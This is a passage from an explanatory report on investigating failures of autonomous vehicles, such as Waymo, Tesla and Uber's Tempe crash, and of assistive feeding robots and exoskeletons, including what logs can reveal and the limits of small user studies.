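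That comparison keeps the car's speed the same and changes the driver. NHTSA is asking a different question, which is how the car should behave near a school when children are arriving. Over a fixed distance, a given braking force reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, and here the reduction was at least

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253, \qquad \sqrt{253} \approx 15.9$$

With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15.9 mph or less would have stopped before it reached the child. The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have arrived at a different moment, but the estimate suggests that a slightly lower approach speed could have mattered as much as fast detection. The car may have been going too fast even if Waymo is right that it reacted better than a person would have.

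### Repairs made before anyone knows the cause

When engineers can't yet fix a fault, they can keep the cars away from the situations that trigger it. Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 began with such restrictions.

Waymo acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. An empty car drove into floodwater on 20 April. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The car had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in how it responded.

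The other recall followed 13 incidents in which cars entered freeway construction zones, sometimes after passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the root cause. They were still working on a software remedy in mid-June, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

Both measures narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive. They can prevent a failure from recurring without explaining it, if the company can predict where the situation will occur. A company can use weather forecasts to predict floods and road maps to locate freeways, but Waymo could not have predicted where its cars would encounter a badly towed pickup.

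### Tesla and end-to-end driving

Uber's software passed human-readable labels and paths from one stage to the next. Tesla is developing end-to-end networks, which merge those stages, so the investigations of its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) are the closest public test of what investigators can learn about such networks. Despite its name, FSD requires a human driver to supervise it.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a Chinese news agency report, says six of the reports described cars that entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Full Self-Driving didn't recognise the signals correctly or didn't stop completely. Tesla updated its software the same week, but the article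 doesn't connect the update to these failures.

NHTSA had been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility since 2024. In March 2026 it moved an investigation of FSD to the engineering stage, usually the last before it decides on a recall. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report, gives totals of 3.2 million cars and nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal.

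These accounts describe what the cars did but don't explain why. A car might run a red light because its network didn't detect the signal, matched it to the wrong lane, or identified it correctly but still didn't stop the car. In a modular car, an engineer could tell which of these happened by checking the list of detections that the perception module passed to the planner, but a purely end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such a list.

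Investigators can still use logs to answer other questions, such as whether the driver overrode the system. In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Investigators can establish this from a record of the driver's inputs, without understanding the network. Otherwise, people might blame the network for something the driver did.

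Speeding is similarly easy to check. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. Investigators could confirm or refute the allegation with a log of speed and position, but the log wouldn't show whether the network had missed the sign or had learned from human drivers to ignore it.

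The next version of FSD may be harder to investigate. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), from Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla favourably, describes a much larger network that couples prediction and control more closely. This might make the car drive better, but it could also remove a point where investigators might have checked whether the prediction or the response was wrong.

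Supervision is a problem for Tesla, as it was for Uber. Soha describes dozens of videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show drivers asleep in moving Teslas. Some owners have defeated the camera that monitors them by covering it with a folded banknote.

### Why was the Tempe crash easier to explain?

Investigators could see in the modular log that the predicted path kept returning to "standing still", but they also needed Uber's description of the software to learn that a change of label erased the earlier positions. Uber could explain that rule because someone had written it, and the same is true of Waymo's rule about blocking a bus. When a network learns its behaviour from data, there may be no written rule to find, however complete the log is.

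After a red-light crash, a company could partly make up for this by replaying the recording with the light changed to green and checking whether the car's planned path changes. But outside investigators usually depend on the company to run such a test. The NTSB depended on Uber for a playback of its sensor data and on Volvo for the braking simulation.

Comparing the Uber and Tesla crashes is an imperfect test of the two designs, because the NTSB has finished investigating the Tempe crash while several of the Tesla investigations are still open. In most of the Tesla cases, a human driver was also supposed to be in charge, which adds a possible cause. A final report on one of the red-light crashes would be better evidence of how much of an end-to-end system's behavior investigators can't explain.

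### How much of each failure was the network?

Public reports usually name a function, such as prediction, without specifying whether a neural network performs it. Even if we assume that one does, the network's error is only part of most of these cases:

| Case | Error in perception or prediction | Design decision | Human supervision | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | changing labels, wrong path | discarding positions, delaying and limiting the braking | distracted operator | one operator instead of two, no formal safety plan |
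| Cruise, 2023 | wrong type of collision | pulling over after a side impact | none in the car | didn't mention the dragging to regulators |
| Waymo, towed pickup | wrong path | none reported | none in the car | none reported |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | misjudged that it was blocking a vehicle | moving out of the way took priority | none in the car | kept operating in school hours against the district's request |
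| Waymo, school bus in January 2026 | not established | an assistant's answer could send the car past the bus | wrong answer | under investigation |

Only the crash with the towed pickup looks like a pure prediction error, perhaps because the sole account of it is a four-page form that Waymo filled in itself. The NTSB found many other causes of the Tempe crash partly because it examined operator training, staffing and state regulation as well as the software.

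Dividing a failure up like this affects what a company has to repair. Changing a rule or adding a second safeguard is often quicker than retraining a network and showing that it hasn't become worse elsewhere. But a changed rule protects only against the consequences it was written for, so a predictor that misjudges buses may cause another failure through a different rule that uses its output.

The human safeguards can also hide how often the software needs help. The public doesn't normally see the questions that Waymo's remote assistants answer, and the January question became known because the answer was wrong. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use such assistants. NHTSA's information request to Waymo covers systems "on or off the vehicle", which could include the assistants.

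### Which failures does the public hear about?

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them. The Tempe crash received a full public investigation because someone died. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often crashes are due to inattentive operators, bad predictions or other causes.

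Disclosure matters as well as severity. The school bus violations are unusually well documented because Austin's buses have cameras that record every passing vehicle, and the district reported what it found. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the district had documented. A district without cameras might have had just as many incidents without knowing about them. Cameras on other buses would also record violations by human drivers. Waymo says human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 of these a year in Austin.

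## How do the difficulties differ for assistive robots?

An assistive robot usually moves more slowly and pushes with much less force than a car, and the person it helps can often stop it or say what went wrong. But that person's body is part of the closed loop and is harder to model than a road or a parked van. Researchers have tested these robots on few people, so they know much less about rare failures than Waymo does. Some of the most detailed field records come from robots that feed people who can't feed themselves.

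### Which parts are neural?

Most assistive robots combine neural networks with conventional software. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robot arm that holds a fork and works as follows:

1. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image on a phone or tablet.
2. A neural network proposes three outlines of the food, and the user picks one.
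3. The arm stabs the food with a preset motion. A learning program can choose among seven motions, but the researchers switched it off in their first study to make the robot more reliable.
4. A face detector of an older, non-neural kind finds the user's face, and conventional software moves the fork to the mouth in a straight line.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that relies more on neural networks. Vision-language models identify the food and predict how to pick it up. A language model chooses the next bite and turns the user's requests into new settings. Conventional controllers still move the arm.

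Other assistive robots divide the work in similar ways, although designs vary:

| Robot | Often neural | Usually conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding arm | finding food, interpreting requests | planning the path, limiting force |
| Walking exoskeleton | estimating the phase of each step, sometimes choosing the torque | driving the motors, limiting torque |
| Powered prosthetic hand | recognising the intended grip from muscle signals | closing the fingers, limiting grip force |
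| General home robot | turning images and instructions into movements | controlling the joints, stopping after a collision |

General home robots rely most heavily on networks, and the LIBERO tests showed that moving a camera can badly affect them. In a feeding arm, engineers can read much of what the networks pass on, such as the outline of a piece of chicken, similar to how they can read a modular car's list of detected objects.

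### Eight people and 207 bites

Nanavati and colleagues first tested their robot with six people in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room. Jenamani and colleagues tested theirs in two people's homes. The totals below are sums of the published results for each meal.

| | Nanavati and colleagues, on campus | Jenamani and colleagues, at home |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2 |
| Meals | 6 | 6, one of them only a drink |
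| Bites picked up | 137 of 182 (75%) | 106 of 122 (87%) |
| Bites brought to the mouth | 94% for one user, 100% for the others | 70 of 76 (92%) |
| Times researchers intervened | 24 | 18 |

The users ate different food in different places, so these figures don't show which robot is better. Both papers treat an 80% success rate in picking up food as good enough for practical use, based on an earlier study of users' opinions. That study reported an ordinary average of 70%. Nanavati and colleagues say they got 80% by taking the geometric mean of the same data. But a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so perhaps they took the geometric mean of the failure rates instead.

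One of the six users then took the robot home for five days and ate ten meals with it. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in only five meals, and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) mentions low light and eating in bed among the conditions that hindered the robot's default behaviour. The user still fed himself every meal, because he could adjust the robot's settings or steer the arm.

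Many of the failures were unrelated to neural networks. Of the 18 interventions that Jenamani and colleagues recorded, 15 involved the hardware or the web interface, including four caused by a damaged marker that the robot used to find the mug. On campus, researchers had to deal with a loose gripper finger and a force sensor that kept disconnecting.

In the two tests in the table, robots fed 207 bites to eight people, three of whom had helped design the robots and co-authored the papers. Even if none of those bites had hurt anyone, the formula for failure-free miles would rule out only an injury rate above about one in 70 bites. At that rate, someone who takes 30 bites at each of three meals a day would be injured more than once a day. The developers of a feeding robot may have only a few dozen meals in which to look for rare failures, compared with Waymo's 271 million miles of driving.

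### The user adapts to the robot

An exoskeleton pushes on a leg that the wearer's muscles are also moving. If it pushes harder, the wearer may relax those muscles, lengthen their stride or tense up, so engineers can't test the controller properly without a person or a model of one.

Such models can be good enough to be useful. In 2024, Shuzhen Luo and colleagues reported training an exoskeleton controller entirely in simulation, with a model of human muscles. People wearing the exoskeleton used about 24% less energy to walk, 13% less to run and 15% less to climb stairs. But these figures are averages over many steps, so they are weak evidence about how often the controller might make someone stumble.

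People also learn to work around a robot's faults. Jenamani and colleagues found that their robot sometimes failed to deliver a bite without detecting the failure, and went back to the plate for more with the food still on the fork. Users learned to make it stab an empty part of the plate so that it would keep the food and try to deliver it again. One user noticed that the robot responded only when they opened their mouth very wide, which let them talk during a meal without the robot bringing the fork.

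An update could turn such a habit into a problem. If developers made the mouth detector more sensitive, it might work better on average, but the robot could start bringing the fork to this user's face during ordinary conversation. To test the update, developers would need to know how each user had adapted to the old version.

### Food is hard to simulate

The obstacles on the simulated track were rigid circles that never moved, whereas a strawberry can squash, slip or roll when a fork touches it. One user's robot picked up a strawberry in only 4 of 17 attempts. Some strawberries were so soft that they slid off as the fork rose, and others moved aside because their curve matched that of the tines. Another user's robot succeeded in 3 of 4 attempts.

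A simulator would need the shape, firmness and slipperiness of each strawberry to predict these results. Even then, food can change during the meal. Jenamani and colleagues note that the same scooping motion may pick up less as the food's consistency changes, so users have to keep adjusting the motion.

Small errors in the robot matter as well. During the home study, the camera's mounting was damaged in transit, which changed the camera's angle. The distance from the camera to the plate also varied by about 10 centimetres between meals. Nanavati and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation in distance, an error of only 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, in the camera's angle could move the fork 5 millimetres off-centre:

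$$0.05 \times 100\ \text{mm} = 5\ \text{mm}$$

That was enough to make food roll away. Neither robot corrects its motion while stabbing the food, so neither can respond when a piece starts to tip. Both research groups want to add this kind of feedback.

### Settings for one person

Car developers try to make one controller that works for everyone on the road, but a feeding robot has to suit one person, and people want very different things. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to the face. Another, who breathes through a tube in the windpipe, has to eat slowly.

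The same person may also need different settings at different meals. *WAFFLE* (2025) compared ways of deciding when to offer the next bite. When eating alone, all 15 participants found the timing appropriate if the robot waited for an open mouth, but only 8 did if it offered bites at fixed intervals. When they ate with others, 11 found the open-mouth timing appropriate and 13 found the fixed intervals appropriate. One likely reason is that people also open their mouths to talk. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that robots used at shared meals have to follow the conversation and the group's behaviour.

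Tuning a robot to one person leaves little data for checking the result. Users of FEAST can invent a gesture, such as shaking their head, and record a few examples of making it and not making it. A language model then writes a program to detect the gesture. In a test with five examples of each kind, these detectors scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for detectors without personal settings. But the researchers apparently measured the score on the same examples they used for tuning, and the participants were people without disabilities imitating limited movement. Five examples are also too few to reliably reveal an occasional error. A detector that mistakes one in ten other movements for the gesture has a 59% chance of passing all five examples in which the user doesn't make it.

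Adjusting a robot's settings through language can also go wrong. One user asked to press a button after taking a sip, but the language model also applied the change to food and face wiping, and the user had to make several more requests to correct it. The software checks every change against a list of permitted values, which can block a dangerous speed. The mistaken setting passed because it was on the list, and the check doesn't test whether the user wanted the change.

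Mistakes matter less for some preferences than for others. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) tested a program that learned people's preferences, including which sauces they liked, from the feedback of 60 people in an online study. A robot can learn whether someone likes ketchup by guessing wrong a few times, but it shouldn't learn how far to put a fork into someone's mouth that way.

### One failed bite, five possible causes

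Suppose a user opens their mouth for a piece of chicken and doesn't get it. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case, a robot that fails to grasp a cup, and point out that the event "records an outcome, not its cause". For the missed bite, an investigator could start with five possible causes:

| Possible cause | What might have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Food detection | the network outlined two pieces as one, and the fork went between them | the saved outline, and an empty fork just after the stab |
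| Grip | the fork pierced the chicken, but it slid off on the way | chicken on the fork in one image and missing from a later one |
| Mouth tracking | the detector mistook a reflection on the forehead for a face | an estimated mouth position that doesn't match the image it came from |
| User movement | the user leaned back after the robot had located their mouth | an estimate that matches its own image but not a later one |
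| Timing | the fork arrived while the user was still chewing, or left too early | a video of the user, with the times when the fork arrived and left |

Suppose the images show the chicken on the fork throughout, which rules out a failure to detect or grip the food. The robot planned to stop 2 centimetres from the mouth, but the video shows a gap of 6 centimetres. The estimated mouth position matches the image the robot calculated it from, so the detector was right, and the user must have moved back 4 centimetres after that image was taken. The video also shows that they had finished chewing and that the robot waited for them, so timing wasn't the problem.

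By the but-for test, the user's movement caused the failure. If the robot located the mouth only once, its design was also a cause, because a robot that kept tracking the mouth could have followed the user. FEAST locates the head once by default, but tracks it continuously when placing food inside the mouth. In Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*, Jenamani criticises systems that locate a face once, on the assumption that the person will stay still.

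The investigator may also want to know whether the user leaned back because of a muscle spasm, a remark from a friend or the sight of a fork coming towards their eyes. The home user in the study by Nanavati and colleagues never managed to stop the robot from approaching at eye level. If a user flinches at the fork, the robot's path caused the movement that caused the failure. The user can tell the investigator whether they flinched or had a spasm, which may not be clear from a video.

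The right explanation may also be missing from the list. During one campus meal, the robot stopped too far from a user's mouth, probably because its map of the surroundings contained an obstacle that didn't exist. The same user was able to eat two other bites by leaning forward, but the software recorded errors because the fork hadn't reached its planned position, so a count based on the software's log would include those bites as failures.

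### Can a robot explain its own failures?

*Why Did I Fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) describes a way to explain failures using a causal model learned from many simulated attempts at a task. The model represents how variables, such as the position of a cube, affect success. After a failure, a program searches for the smallest change to those variables that the model predicts would have led to success. The program then gives the difference as the explanation, for example that the robot placed the upper cube too far to the right.

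When compared with real robots, the simulation-trained models were 70% accurate for stacking cubes and 72% accurate for dropping balls into a container. For feeding, the model's variables could include the fork's distance from the centre of the food. But this method's output can't include anything its model leaves out, such as an imaginary obstacle or a remark from a friend.

Vision-language models don't need a fixed list of variables, since they can describe whatever is in the images. The 57% agreement with an expert that Gupta and colleagues measured on real robots came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tried. That test had only 30 recordings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. Four other general-purpose models scored between 10% and 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 42% or 43% when it received images taken at regular intervals instead of at moments when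 the scene changed.

Two models specially trained on robot failures did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separately scored comparison on real recordings, AHA-13B got 47% and RoboFAC-7B got 13%, while Gemini got 55%. The gap between Gemini and AHA-13B is only two or three recordings, so it could easily be chance. The recordings show kitchen tasks, not feeding, so they don't test whether a model can recognise that a person flinched.

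FEAST offers a more limited kind of explanation. Users can ask about its settings and recent actions, and a language model answers from the robot's records. The user with the button problem asked how the robot decided that a transfer was complete, learned that it was waiting for the button, and corrected the setting. This works because the settings are readable. The same records wouldn't show why a network had failed to find a piece of broccoli. Jenamani and colleagues also warn that the language model can give wrong answers.

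### Slow, weak and easy to stop?

Low speed and force make many failures less dangerous. The arm that Nanavati and colleagues tested stops approaching the face if the fork meets a force of more than 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. Its software also stops the arm if half a second passes without a signal that the safety equipment is working. In most of the campus meals, the fork's top speed near the mouth was 12 centimetres per second, so it could move 6 centimetres in that time, while a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 7.5 metres. FEAST's fork is designed to break at a weak point under too much force, leaving only the tip in the user's mouth.

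Safety limits, such as a cap on the robot's force, don't depend on a network being right, so engineers can test them separately. But they don't prevent every kind of harm. A robot that stays within its force limit can still offer food to someone who is coughing, and the person could choke.

The user's ability to stop the robot is valuable but not fully reliable. During one meal on campus, the arm swung unexpectedly far, and a researcher pressed the emergency button. The button didn't register, so another researcher shut down the software. At the next person's meal, the arm again swung too far, but this time the user pressed the button and the arm stopped at once. The team replaced the button's worn adapter only after this second swing.

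The team also changed the software to reject any plan with a large swing. At the next meal, the arm reached a position where the only plan it found in time included a large swing, so it couldn't continue until a researcher relaxed the limit.

Users can find it hardest to give a feeding robot ordinary commands when the fork is at their mouth. One user controlled the robot by voice and couldn't do so while chewing. Another had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick he operated with his mouth. A FEAST user couldn't see the screen while the robot was wiping their face, and suggested putting a small display on the gripper.

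For some assistive robots, stopping can itself be dangerous. A feeding arm can usually stop where it is without hurting anyone, but an exoskeleton that cuts its power halfway up a staircase may make the wearer fall.
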